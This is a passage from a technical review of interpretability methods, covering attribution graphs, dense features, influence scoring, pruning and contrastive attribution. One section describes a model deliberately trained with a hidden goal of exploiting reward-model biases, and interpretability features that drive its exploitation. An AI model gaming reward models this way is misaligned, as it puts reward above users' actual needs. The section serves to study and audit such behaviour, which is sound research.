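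| Position | Distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence | Correlation with that distance |
| Context-binding | Which of the main ideas in the current text is active | Steering changes the topic of the continuation |
| Nullspace | Directions that hardly affect the logits directly | Removing some of them changes how spread out the predictions are |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | Output weights |
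| Meaningful-word | Whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Correlation with parts of speech |
| PCA | The direction in which the model's activity varies most | Alignment with that direction |

Interventions support only the context-binding and nullspace types. For the context-binding pairs on which steering worked best, an AI judge compared the steered text with examples on which each feature had fired. It called at most 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same context, but 53% to 80% when they came from other contexts. The meaning of these features thus seems to depend on the text, which makes a fixed label unreliable.

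Nullspace features show how a feature can affect the output without favouring any answer. Before the model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's overall size. Write the final vector as $u + n$, where the output matrix reads $u$ and ignores $n$, and the two are at right angles. The logit of token $i$, with output vector $w_i$, is then proportional to

$$z_i \propto \frac{w_i \cdot u}{\sqrt{|u|^2 + |n|^2}}$$

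Increasing $n$ shrinks all the logits by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. If $u$ has length 3 and $n$ grows from 0 to 4, the length of the whole vector grows from 3 to 5, and each logit shrinks to three fifths of its previous value. A lead of 2 logits becomes 1.2, so the odds of the leading token against its rival fall from about 7.4 to 3.3.

Sun and colleagues found a pair of nullspace features that closely tracked how spread out the model's predictions were. Removing the pair made the predictions more concentrated, but the effect was much smaller when they froze the normalisation, which is always frozen in an attribution graph. Such a feature would therefore look almost inert in a graph, even though it changes the model's confidence. Removing some other nullspace features had a negligible effect on confidence.

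Alphabet features are common near the output. At layer 25, Sun and colleagues found 21 dense ones, a fifth of the layer's dense features. The layer therefore has about 105 dense features. Each fires on more than 10% of tokens, so at least ten of them are active on an average token. An alphabet feature that promotes tokens starting with "A" would not help choose between "Austin" and "Albany", but it could help choose between "Austin" and "Sacramento".

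The six types cover less than half of the dense features, and Sun and colleagues studied mainly one model. They suspect that some of the other dense features are noisy mixtures of sparse ones. It is still unknown whether many dense features have any function.

### Copies of a feature at different positions

A feature that stays active throughout a phrase adds a node to the graph at every position. Lindsey and colleagues often see such features, which they describe as "smeared" across positions. The copies could have different roles, but they typically have similar incoming and outgoing edges, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that some features maintain a stable representation of the context. If a feature fires on eight tokens in a row, its eight nodes may represent only one piece of information.

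Positions with similar edges may still matter unequally, because attention may move the information from only some of them. When Haiku completes a rhyming couplet with a line ending in "rabbit", features for "rabbit" and "habit" are active on the line break before that line. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features and activated one for "green", one position at a time. The intervention affected the last word only when they applied it at the line break.

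Many features at earlier positions are active because the model predicts a next token at every position. On "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", for example, the activity at "plays" helps to predict "the". Only attention moves information between positions, so a last-layer feature at "plays", which writes after the final attention step, cannot affect the prediction of "basketball". A feature a few layers earlier has only a few attention steps left through which to affect it. Consistent with this, Lindsey and colleagues often find that after pruning, the final position has nodes in all layers, while earlier positions usually keep only nodes from the earlier layers.

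### Features with several facets

Features often represent a specific combination of concepts, and only one of them may be relevant to a given prompt. For example, a feature for law and government in Texas is active when Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Its decoder vector is the same on every prompt, so it always writes both its Texas and law facets to the residual stream. The rest of the prompt helps determine which later features respond.

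Suppose that this feature adds 1 to the input of a "say Austin" feature and 1 to the input of a "Texas courts" feature, and that both have a threshold of 2. If the word "capital" adds another 1.5 to "say Austin" and nothing to "Texas courts", only "say Austin" fires. On a prompt about a lawsuit in Dallas, the reverse could happen. (The numbers and the "Texas courts" feature are invented.)

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features as a group and activated California features instead, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the Texas facet. The test did not separate the Texas facet from the law facet, so the claim that the law facet is not especially relevant here comes from comparing the feature's label with the prompt.

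Their study of opposites gives a rough idea of how much a feature's importance can vary between prompts. They asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese and grouped 27 features into the parts of the circuit that the languages share. Twenty of these were active on all three prompts, but only ten remained in all three graphs after pruning. The other ten were each pruned from at least one graph because they had too little influence there.

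### Features tied to a format

Some features are active whenever a text has a certain format, whatever its content. Haiku's "can't answer" features, for example, depend partly on the dialogue format. The clearest measurements come from a model that Marks and colleagues trained to have a hidden goal. Developers often train language models with a reward model, which scores their responses. Marks and colleagues gave their model invented documents about flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of these flaws.

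Lindsey and colleagues trained a CLT with 10 million features on this model and found a feature for the reward-model biases. In ordinary text, it fires almost only on discussions of the invented study or the biases. But when they put each of 100 short questions or statements into a dialogue between a human and an assistant, it fired in all 100. Without the dialogue format, it fired for only one, a request for a poem, and one of the biases concerns poems. Five related features fired in 19% to 100% of the dialogues and in at most 3% of the texts without the format.

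Lindsey and colleagues think that training tied the concept of these biases to the assistant character. The features are probably background activity in a dialogue unrelated to the biases, but they can strongly affect the response when a bias is relevant. After the model had written a one-line poem, suppressing the features reduced the probability that it would add a second poem about the task from about 48% to 12%. After a list of law schools, 42% of sampled responses told the user to call the emergency services about crimes and 56% encouraged voting. Suppression reduced these shares to 6% and 0%.

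The soup example is harder to classify. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The bias features promoted this answer directly and through features for baking ingredients, but this path was quite weak. Features for ordinary recipe contexts, such as herbs, had stronger paths to "chocolate", probably because training had also made the model favor chocolate in recipes generally. Even so, steering negatively on the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables".

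A weak path can have this effect if the lead is small or the steering is strong. Suppose a feature contributes $c$ to the lead of "chocolate" over "vegetables", and the total lead is $m$. Setting the feature to zero reduces the lead by $c$. Setting it to $-k$ times its original activation reduces the lead by $(1+k)c$, if the effect stays linear. With $c = 0.3$ and $m = 1$, removing the feature leaves "chocolate" ahead by 0.7, but steering with $k = 3$ puts "vegetables" ahead by 0.2. The result therefore shows that the bias features can influence the choice, but not that the model would have answered "vegetables" if they had been inactive.

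### Features that support a different answer

On the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for "4 + 5" have opposing effects. They promote 9 directly but also feed the later features that lead to 27.

As an invented example, suppose that the "4 + 5" features add 2 to the logit of 9 directly and 3 to the logit of 27 through later features. In total they favour 27 by 1, although their direct effect alone favours 9. The same features could cause an error on this prompt if the features for the type of expression were too weak. Lindsey and colleagues infer these roles from the graph, which they describe as "suggestive" of a general way the model reuses its calculations.

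Features for a rival answer can also be active without contributing to the correct one. Lindsey and colleagues described to Haiku a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and pain in the upper right of her abdomen, and asked which other symptom a doctor should check for. Haiku suggested visual disturbances, which are a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were also active. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the most likely suggestion became decreased appetite, a common symptom of those disorders.

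The features for the bile duct disorders favour some answers over others, so they are not generic. They reduced the actual answer's lead and supported an alternative, which became the model's answer when the original one lost its support. A reader looking only for the reasons behind "visual disturbances" could leave them out, but they help explain how close the model was to a different response.

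### Late features that lower the likely token

Lindsey and colleagues often found late-layer features that fire just before a particular token but have strong negative output weights to it. On the Dallas prompt, one of these features lowers the logit of "Austin" when "Austin" is likely to come next. Someone who labelled the feature only from the texts on which it fires would probably call it a "say Austin" feature and get the direction of its effect wrong.

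They suspect that these features regulate the model's confidence, but they are unsure of the exact role and do not know why such features are so common or why they are prominent only in late layers. The training loss suggests one reason. Suppose that the rest of the model gives a token a probability of 95% in contexts where it comes next only 85% of the time. Training pushes the two figures together, as it does for features that respond to "=", and a late feature can close the gap by lowering the token's logit by

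$$\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} - \ln\frac{0.85}{0.15} \approx 1.2$$

and the token remains the most likely one. Unlike a nullspace feature, which scales all logits together, this feature acts on one token in particular.

Such a feature may do more than lower confidence. A similar feature in the rhyming couplet lowers "rabbit" but raises "ra" and "bit", so it might partly shift probability towards writing the same word in pieces.

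### How much of the activity later computation uses

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) directly compares similarly active features on tasks that a model has to infer from examples in its prompt. On one task, removing nine selected features at the last position reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing random sets of nine features with similar activity reduced it to an average of 93.6%. Activity alone would not have distinguished the nine important features from the others. But the random features may still have affected the model's confidence, or had functions that accuracy on this task does not measure.

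In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) measured what share of a model's activity carries concepts into its answers. For each token in the vocabulary, they found the direction in the residual stream that most increases the model's tendency to produce that token now or later, averaged over a thousand texts. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 of these directions are active at a typical position in the middle layers, and together they never explain more than 10% of the variance in the model's activity.

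The team then split the model's representation of a concept, such as a sport, into a part along these directions and a remainder. The first part contained only 6% to 7% of the variance. The researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category and name it. While it did so, they swapped the item's representation for another item's. When they swapped only the first part, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, at the same magnitude, did so in 5%.

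Most of the activity that represented the concept therefore had little effect on which item the model named, though the model may use it for other purposes. When the researchers removed the ten strongest of these directions at each position across a band of layers, the model still predicted most ordinary text much as before and could classify sentiment, but it did much worse at multi-step reasoning. The measurements are shares of variance in the residual stream, so they do not give the proportion of features in an attribution graph that are inert or generic.

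## Influence scores and pruning

Ameisen and colleagues score each node of an attribution graph by all of its paths to the output, then delete the nodes with the lowest scores. They use all paths because a feature's activation is a poor measure of its importance, and its direct edge to the output omits its effects through other features. Pruning removes most inert features but tends to keep generic ones, because the score measures how much a node contributes regardless of which answer it supports.

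### How to compute the score

Arrange the edge weights in a matrix with a row for each target $t$ and a column for each source $s$. The first step is to take the absolute value of every weight. The second is to divide each row by its sum, so that the inputs of every node add up to 1:

$$\hat{A}_{ts} = \frac{|A_{s \to t}|}{\sum_{s'} |A_{s' \to t}|}$$

The strength of a path is the product of the normalised weights along it. If a feature supplies half the input of a second feature, which supplies 2/7 of the input of an output token, the path through both has a strength of 1/7. The matrix $\hat{A}^2$ contains the total strength of all two-step paths between each pair of nodes, $\hat{A}^3$ that of all three-step paths, and so on. The third step adds them all up to give the influence matrix:

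$$B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \cdots = (I - \hat{A})^{-1} - I$$

The series ends after finitely many terms because the graph has no loops. In the last step, the influence of node $s$ is the average of its entries in the rows for the output tokens $k$, weighted by the tokens' probabilities:

$$\text{inf}(s) = \sum_{k} p_k\, B_{ks}$$

A node's influence score is also the probability that a random walk backward through the graph passes through it. The walk starts at an output token chosen at random according to the model's probabilities. At each step it moves to one of the current node's inputs, choosing each with a probability equal to its normalised weight, and it stops when it reaches a node without inputs.

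The published pseudocode multiplies $B$ by the token probabilities on the wrong side. Since no edges leave the output tokens, that version would give every feature a score of zero, so reimplementations should use the formula above.

### From scores to a smaller graph

To prune the nodes, Ameisen and colleagues sort them by influence and keep the highest-scoring ones until their scores add up to 80% of the total. They then recompute the scores on the smaller graph and prune its edges. An edge's score is its normalised weight times its target's influence, or times the token's probability if the target is an output. They keep the highest-scoring edges that together make up 98% of the total.

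These settings typically reduce the number of nodes about 10-fold and the number of edges about 500-fold. For long prompts, the researchers can avoid building the full graph. They start from the output, repeatedly add the inputs of the most influential nodes found so far, and stop at a chosen number of nodes.

The 80% threshold applies to a total that counts a path once for every node on it, so long chains of features count for more than short ones. The remaining nodes therefore don't necessarily explain 80% of the answer's logit. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary. They chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read. An example by Hanna and colleagues uses 80% for nodes but 95% for edges.

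### Completeness and replacement scores

Two other scores measure how much of a graph's influence comes from features rather than error nodes, which represent the parts of the model's activity that the transcoder did not reproduce.

The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from features or token embeddings, with nodes weighted by their influence. The replacement score is the share of influence that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes it as the fraction of paths from embeddings to outputs that run entirely through features. It is also the probability that the random walk ends at a token embedding instead of an error node.

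The replacement score is stricter because a path with even one error node doesn't count toward it. Suppose every node gets 90% of its input from features or embeddings and 10% from errors. The completeness score is then 0.9 however long the paths are, but if each path has three steps, the replacement score is only $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$. This helps explain why cross-layer transcoders, which give shorter paths, have much better replacement scores than per-layer transcoders. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while per-layer transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37.

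More recent transcoders score similarly on replacement. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares four designs on 100 prompts, and the best design scored 0.617 for replacement and 0.902 for completeness. These figures come from a different model and set of prompts, so they do not show how much transcoders have improved since 2025.

The same damage can also affect the two scores very differently. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) edited single facts in Gemma-2 2B, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in, but kept the CLT trained on the original model. On prompts about the edited fact, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3 and the median completeness score by only about 0.06.

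To measure how much is lost in pruning, Ameisen and colleagues count the pruned nodes as errors and recalculate the scores. They give the following results for the acronym prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the 18-layer model completes with "SG".

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
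| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Reducing the pruning threshold from 0.95 to 0.9 removes 99 nodes and lowers completeness by 0.04. Reducing it from 0.8 to 0.7 removes only 28 nodes but lowers completeness by 0.12, about ten times as much per node. Most nodes in the full graph therefore have very little influence each, and removing them lowers completeness only slightly.

A graph can have high scores and still be hard to understand. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) points out that a graph built from all of a model's ordinary neurons has a replacement score of 1.0 because it has no reconstruction error, even though neurons are often hard to interpret. The scores also don't separate generic features from answer-specific ones, so a path through "say a number" counts as much as an equally strong path through "the sum ends in 5".

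### How much the result depends on the thresholds

*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) pruned each attribution graph with nine combinations of node and edge thresholds, using 50 short factual and arithmetic prompts for Gemma-2 2B and 20 for Llama-3.2 1B. Some combinations kept few nodes but many of their edges, and others did the opposite. On average, two prunings of the same graph shared only about a third of the edges that appeared in either (33% for Gemma and 35% for Llama).

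Parekh suggests keeping only the edges that survive every combination. On 20 prompts, he replaced the activations of the nodes in this consensus graph with their activations on a prompt with a different answer, and measured how far the output logits moved towards that answer. The average shift was 19.4 for the consensus nodes, 6.8 for random nodes, and 1.6 for other nodes with similar influence. If this result holds on more prompts, nodes with similar influence can differ a lot in how much they affect the answer, and surviving several thresholds is useful extra evidence that a node affects it. This test does not help remove generic features, though, because a node with very high influence survives at any reasonable threshold.

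### Does influence predict the effect of ablation?

The influence score describes the local replacement model, so it could be wrong about the original one. Ameisen and colleagues tested it by ablating (switching off) each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts in turn. They measured the change in the model's output with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The logarithm of this change correlated best with the logarithm of the feature's influence, next best with that of its direct edge to the output, and least with that of its activation. Paths through other features therefore carry information that direct edges do not.

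A second test measured how ablating one feature changed the activations of later features. The influence of one feature on another had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.72 with the relative size of this change. Few pairs had high influence and no effect, or low influence and a large effect.

This is good evidence that the score can identify features that hardly matter. But with a correlation of 0.72, influence accounts for only roughly half of the variation in the ranks (0.72² ≈ 0.52). Some of the agreement also comes from the design of the experiment. Ameisen and colleagues note that their interventions are nearly certain to confirm direct effects between features, because freezing the attention patterns makes those effects linear. Only effects that pass through other features really test the graph. A high correlation over all features may also mainly reflect the difference between the many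 that do almost nothing and the few that do something, and so be weak evidence about the order among the top ten.

More importantly, neither test measures whether a feature favours one answer over another. The KL divergence includes any change to the output, such as a shift from numbers to words. In the invented example, removing the "say a number" feature N changes the output by a KL divergence of 0.43, while removing either the "sum ends in 5" feature S or the "sum is near 92" feature M changes it by 0.36. N therefore ranks as the most important of the three, although it is the generic one. The second test uses the absolute size of the change in activation, so it also ignores whether one feature excites or suppresses another.

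For up to 24 edited facts, Friedman and Song ranked features by their influence on a single answer and set the top 5% together to multiples of their activations in the unedited model. This lowered the logit of the old answer (such as "Paris") by 41.3, about as much as the 42.4 from their own method, which looks for features that change after the edit. When they restricted their method to the features that changed the most, the influence ranking lowered the logit more, by 35.3 compared with 24.8. It raised the logit of the new answer ("Rome") less, by 5.90 compared with 9.98. These effects are very large because Friedman and Song chose the steering strength that worked best for each set.

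The difference probably arises because many of the features with the most influence on "Rome" in the edited model, such as features for cities in general, are already active when the original model answers "Paris". Strengthening them does little to favour Rome in particular.

### Why generic features survive pruning

If nothing downstream uses the output of a feature, the feature's influence is close to zero and pruning removes it. A generic feature has large edges to the output tokens, but the influence calculation does not compare those edges with each other.

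The influence of N, S and M is easy to work out if we include only their edges to the output. The probabilities are 0.757 for 95, 0.102 for 85 and 0.102 for 92. The remaining 4% is for "the", and none of the three features contributes to it.

| Feature | Share of input to 95 | Share of input to 85 | Share of input to 92 | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N, "say a number" | 3/7 | 3/5 | 3/5 | 0.45 |
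| S, "the sum ends in 5" | 2/7 | 2/5 | 0 | 0.26 |
| M, "the sum is near 92" | 2/7 | 0 | 2/5 | 0.26 |

For N, for example, the calculation is

$$0.757 \times \tfrac{3}{7} + 0.102 \times \tfrac{3}{5} + 0.102 \times \tfrac{3}{5} \approx 0.45$$

The generic feature, N, ranks first because it contributes 3 to each number, while S and M contribute only 2. Its shares of the inputs to the wrong answers, 85 and 92, also add to its score. Scoring influence on 95 alone, as Friedman and Song do with their target answers, would not change the order. N would score 0.43, and S and M would score 0.29 each.

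Pruning makes this worse. N accounts for 47% of the total influence of the three features, and N and S together for 73%. With a threshold of 80%, N survives with only one of S and M, and the choice between them is arbitrary because they are tied. With a threshold of 70%, only N survives, and the pruned graph would explain why the model gave a number but not why the number was 95. A real graph has far more nodes, so the cut would be less abrupt, but pruning would still favour the same kind of feature.

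Redundancy widens the gap between influence and importance. With a second, identical "say a number" feature, each has an influence of about 0.32, compared with 0.18 for S and for M. Yet removing either one has almost no effect, whereas removing S lowers the probability of 95 by 0.32. The score divides credit for the number tokens' logits among the features that contribute to them, but it doesn't reflect that the model already had more than enough support for numbers.

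Generic features also score higher when they write directly to the output, because their influence isn't split with other inputs along the way. Suppose the "_6 + _9" feature supplies half of S's input, and S would fall below its threshold without it. Removing "_6 + _9" would then have the same effect on the output as removing S, but its influence through S would be only half of S's influence, about 0.13.

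Hanna and Ameisen (2026, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*) found what looks like the same pattern in real models. They gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" comes after it. Some features at the last position represent the planned word "accountant" and help to decide between "a" and "an". Only a small share of the total influence passed through these features. Hanna and Ameisen think much of the rest probably passed through features that recognise the need for an article and raise "a" and "an" together, although they did not measure this directly.

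Their interventions showed that the planning features matter despite their small share. Setting them to zero made the correct article less likely on prompts that required "an". When a model had failed to choose the required "an", raising the planning features to five times their usual activation greatly improved its predictions. Neither change had much effect on prompts that required "a", the more common article, which the models tend to choose by default. Someone who looked only at the influence scores could easily have dismissed these features, even though they decided the harder cases.

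### What absolute values hide

Taking absolute values also discards whether an edge raises or lowers its target. In the Michael Jordan graph, the score counts the basketball features' negative edges to "football" as influence on "football", as if the features supported that answer. Ameisen and colleagues mention the option of clamping negative edges to zero, which removes the edges to "football". Either way, the score doesn't show that these features separate the two answers.

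Absolute values can also make a feature with no overall effect look like the most influential one. Suppose feature F is the only input to two later features, G and H. G raises the logit of 95 by 3, and H lowers it by 3. A fourth feature, K, raises it by 4. The logit is therefore 3 − 3 + 4 = 4. Removing F turns off both G and H, which leaves the logit at 4.

The absolute inputs to 95 from G, H and K are 3, 3 and 4, so their influences are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. G and H get all their input from F, so F's influence is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, the highest of the four.

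| Feature | Influence with absolute values | Influence with negative edges clamped | Signed effect on the logit of 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0 |
| K | 0.40 | 0.57 | +4 |
| G | 0.30 | 0.43 | +3 |
| H | 0.30 | 0 | −3 |

Clamping lowers F's score but still counts the path through G and ignores the path through H that cancels it. It also leaves out H, which does lower the logit. Only the signed sum gives F a score of zero.

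Exact cancellation is probably rare, but partial cancellation may well be common. Many graphs contain late features that suppress the token the model is about to produce. If an earlier feature activates both one of these and a "say Austin" feature, both paths would add to the earlier feature's influence score. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) measures cancellation by comparing a gross contribution, which adds up the sizes of all the positive and negative paths, with a net contribution, which lets them cancel. For F, the gross contribution is 6 and the net is 0. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) also warns that ranking connections by absolute attribution can select ones with opposing effects.

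### Signed scores and other alternatives

The simplest signed score multiplies a feature's activation by the gradient of the output, so that every path keeps its sign:

$$\text{attr}(s) = a_s \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial a_s}$$

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) argues for using signed sums rather than absolute values or only the positive parts. Contributions along different paths add up, even when the paths share edges. The paper also notes the main limit of this approach, that ablation is not linear. Removing a component changes the inputs to the remaining ones and therefore what they compute, so the signed sum may not match the actual effect.

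Signed scores are also less convenient for pruning. Positive and negative scores can nearly cancel out, so it is unclear what it would mean to keep the nodes that make up 80% of the total. With absolute values, every share is between 0 and 1 and the running total always increases. One compromise is to calculate the effect with signs and take absolute values only for the ranking. F would then get zero, and H would rank as high as G.

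*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses the signed score but prunes during the calculation. The standard method calculates all the scores first and then removes the nodes below a threshold. Hierarchical attribution, the paper's method, works backwards from the output and removes each node as soon as its score is too low, so earlier nodes get no credit for paths through removed nodes. The scores of the remaining starting nodes add up exactly to the output's value in the pruned graph, so researchers can see how much of the output the graph explains without running the model again.

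Hierarchical attribution consistently recovered more of the output logit than the standard method did with the same number of nodes. The comparison covered 30 thresholds and used 20 prompts in which GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to".

But cutting nodes early can bring back the problem of cancelling paths. The rule, as Ge and colleagues define it, cuts any node whose signed score is below the threshold. With a threshold of 1, it would cut H, whose score is −3, before calculating the score of F. Only the path through G would be left, and F would get a score of +3 instead of 0. The pruned graph would also recover a logit of 7 when the true value is 4, so recovering more of the logit doesn't always mean the graph is more accurate.

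Work from 2026 has produced variants of the score but no agreed replacement. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the same absolute, normalised influence matrix to diffusion models. *SCAN* (2026) also adds up paths of all lengths with a matrix formula and prunes with a cumulative threshold. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) differs more from the original score. It gradually increases the strength of an intervention from zero and adds up each feature's contribution along the way, which accounts for nonlinear effects. It then selects the features with the largest absolute totals.

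None of these changes separates N from S and M. N's signed contribution to the logit of 95 is +3, while S and M contribute +2 each, so N still ranks first when every sign is correct. The signed score fixes the mistake about F, which has no net effect on 95, but N does raise the logit of 95. It also raises the logits of 85 and 92 by the same amount, which a score for 95 alone does not measure.

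## Attributing to the difference between two answers

The "say a number" feature N raises the logits of 95 and 85 equally, so subtracting one logit from the other removes N's contribution. This also changes the question from "why 95?" to "why 95 rather than 85?" The answer the model could have given but didn't, here 85, is called the foil.

### Contrastive explanation of language models

The philosopher Peter Lipton wrote about contrastive explanation in 1990, and Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, applied the idea to language models by scoring the words of the prompt rather than internal features. For example, GPT-2 completes "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary methods usually give the highest score to "from", which requires a verb ending in "-ing" but doesn't explain why the verb was "barking". The contrastive explanation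 points to "dog" as the reason the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying", and to "stop" as the reason it predicted "barking" rather than "walking". The word "from" has much the same role here as N has in addition.

One of their scores multiplies the embedding $x_i$ of a word by the gradient of the difference between the logits of the target $t$ and the foil $f$:

$$S^*(x_i) = \nabla_{x_i}\left(z_t - z_f\right) \cdot x_i$$

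The other two use the size of this gradient and the effect of erasing the word.

Yin and Neubig first tested the scores on pairs of sentences in which grammar determines the choice between two words. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", "teenagers" rules out "herself", so a good explanation should give it a high score. They wrote rules to find the deciding word for 12 types of sentence pair and used them to check explanations of GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, a similar model. Contrastive scores matched the deciding words better overall, while ordinary scores did not always do better than random numbers. For most methods, the advantage of contrastive scores was larger when the deciding word was further from the prediction.

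They also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred, and collected 4,000 guesses. The students were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 63.1% to 64.0% with ordinary explanations and 64.6% to 65.6% with contrastive ones. Adding a foil improved accuracy by only about 1.5 percentage points, though the improvement was statistically significant. The difference in the students' opinions was much larger for explanations based on erasing words, where they called 65% of the contrastive ones useful, compared with 47% of the ordinary ones. People may therefore like contrastive explanations more than they benefit from them, and the arithmetic is a better argument for using a foil in attribution graphs.

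### A feature's contribution to a logit difference

Let $o_{s,i}$ be the output weight of feature $s$ for token $i$, the amount by which one unit of the feature's activation directly raises that token's logit. The feature's direct contribution to the lead of $t$ over $f$ is its activation times the difference between its two output weights:

$$C_s(t, f) = a_s \left(o_{s,t} - o_{s,f}\right)$$

The invented features Q and R are both active in the choice between 95 and 94. Q has an activation of 10 and an output weight of 0.2 for both answers, so it contributes 10 × (0.2 − 0.2) = 0 to the difference between the answers. R has an activation of only 1, but its output weights are 1.5 for 95 and −0.5 for 94, so it contributes 1 × (1.5 + 0.5) = 2.

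Calculating these contributions takes very little extra work. If a graph already has nodes for both answers, one can subtract each feature's edge to the foil from its edge to the target. Otherwise, one can run a single backward pass from the difference between the two tokens' output vectors. The contributions keep their signs, and if one includes the prompt's embeddings, the error terms and any constant biases, they add up to the target's actual lead over the foil in the model.

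### How the foil changes the explanation

The table gives the contributions of N, S and M to the lead of 95 over four foils. N adds 3 to every number, S adds 2 to numbers ending in 5, and M adds 2 to numbers near 92.

| Foil | N, "say a number" | S, "the sum ends in 5" | M, "the sum is near 92" | Lead of 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 92 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Mean of 85 and 92 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
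| "the" | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The model seems to have used only the size of the sum when the foil is 85, and only the last digit when the foil is 92. Both results are correct, but someone who saw only one would miss half of the calculation. The foil determines which computation is visible, and S can drop to zero just because the foil also ends in 5.

Averaging over several foils avoids this, as long as they differ from the answer in different ways. Averaging over 75, 85 and 105 would still give S a score of zero, since they all end in 5.

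The last row shows that N becomes the most important feature when the foil isn't a number. (The three contributions add up to 7 instead of 3 because "the" has a logit of 4 from elsewhere.)

In a real model, a roughly generic feature will rarely score exactly zero. For example, the feature that promotes small and round numbers would probably have a negative contribution when the foil is 100, as if it opposed the answer, but its contribution might be close to zero when the foil is 85.

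Yin and Neubig found evidence that foils fall into groups. They took frequent words as targets, compared each with 10,000 foils across 500 sentences, and grouped the foils by which words in the prompt made the target more likely than the foil. For the target "he", one group contained "she", "her" and "herself". For the singular noun "page", one group contained plurals such as "tabs", "icons" and "doors". Grouping words by similar embeddings would have given different groups. If foils that are numbers also fall into groups, a few well-chosen ones could replace hundreds, perhaps one with the right last digit but the wrong size, and one with the right size but the wrong last digit.

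The model's second most likely token can be a poor foil because it may be the same answer in another form. In the rhyming couplet, for example, "rabbit" competes with "ra", the first piece of the same word. Contrasting them would explain how the model divides the word into tokens, but not why it chose that word.

### Separating "a number" from "which number"

One can also avoid choosing a foil by comparing 95 with all other numbers. The probability of 95 is the probability of any number times the share of 95 among the numbers, so its logarithm is a sum:

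$$\ln P(95) = \ln P(\text{number}) + \ln P(95 \mid \text{number})$$

The first term is about the type of answer and the second is about its value. As before, a feature's contribution to the second term is approximately its effect on 95, $d_{95}$, minus its average effect on all numbers, $\sum_{j \in A} q_j d_j$. Here $A$ is the set of number tokens and $q_j$ is the share of number $j$.

N has the same effect on every number, so it contributes 3 − 3 = 0. S raises 95 and 85, whose shares are 0.787 and 0.107, so it contributes

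$$2 - (0.787 \times 2 + 0.107 \times 2) \approx 0.21$$

The result for M is the same, with 92 in place of 85.

These numbers are much smaller than the effects of removing the features. The table compares the two, with all values in natural logarithms.

| Feature | Estimated effect on "a number" | Estimated effect on "which number" | Loss in "a number" after removal | Loss in "which number" after removal |
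|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 0.11 | 0 | 0.54 | 0 |
| S | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| M | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.52 |

The estimates are too low because of saturation. S helps 95 against 92 but not against 85, so the benefit of strengthening it slightly is proportional to the share of 92. With S fully active, that share is only 0.107, so strengthening S further gains little, with a slope of 2 × 0.107 ≈ 0.21. As S gets weaker, the share of 92 rises to 0.468 and the slope to 0.94. The total loss from removing S is 0.52 because it accumulates over this whole range of slopes.

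Saturation does not change the ranking of the features on the second term. Since the shares add up to 1, one can rewrite the contribution as

$$d_{95} - \sum_{j \in A} q_j d_j = (1 - q_{95})\left(d_{95} - \sum_{j \in A,\, j \neq 95} \frac{q_j}{1 - q_{95}}\, d_j\right)$$

The expression in the large brackets is a contrast between 95 and the probability-weighted average of the foils. In the example, 85 and 92 are equally likely, so the contrast is with their simple mean, and it equals 1 for both S and M. The factor in front is 0.213 for every feature. If the model gave 95 a probability of 99%, the factor would be 0.01 and every feature would appear to contribute almost nothing. Dropping the factor gives a logit difference that does not shrink as the model becomes more confident and still compares 95 with all its serious competitors.

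### What centring the logits removes

Some attribution graphs already subtract the mean logit from each token's logit. Hanna and Ameisen, who used circuit-tracer to study Qwen-3 models, define the target vector of an output node as the token's output vector minus the mean output vector of the whole vocabulary. A feature's edge to the node is then its effect on that token's logit minus its average effect on all logits. A feature therefore gets no credit for changing every logit by the same amount, which makes sense because such a change leaves the probabilities the same.

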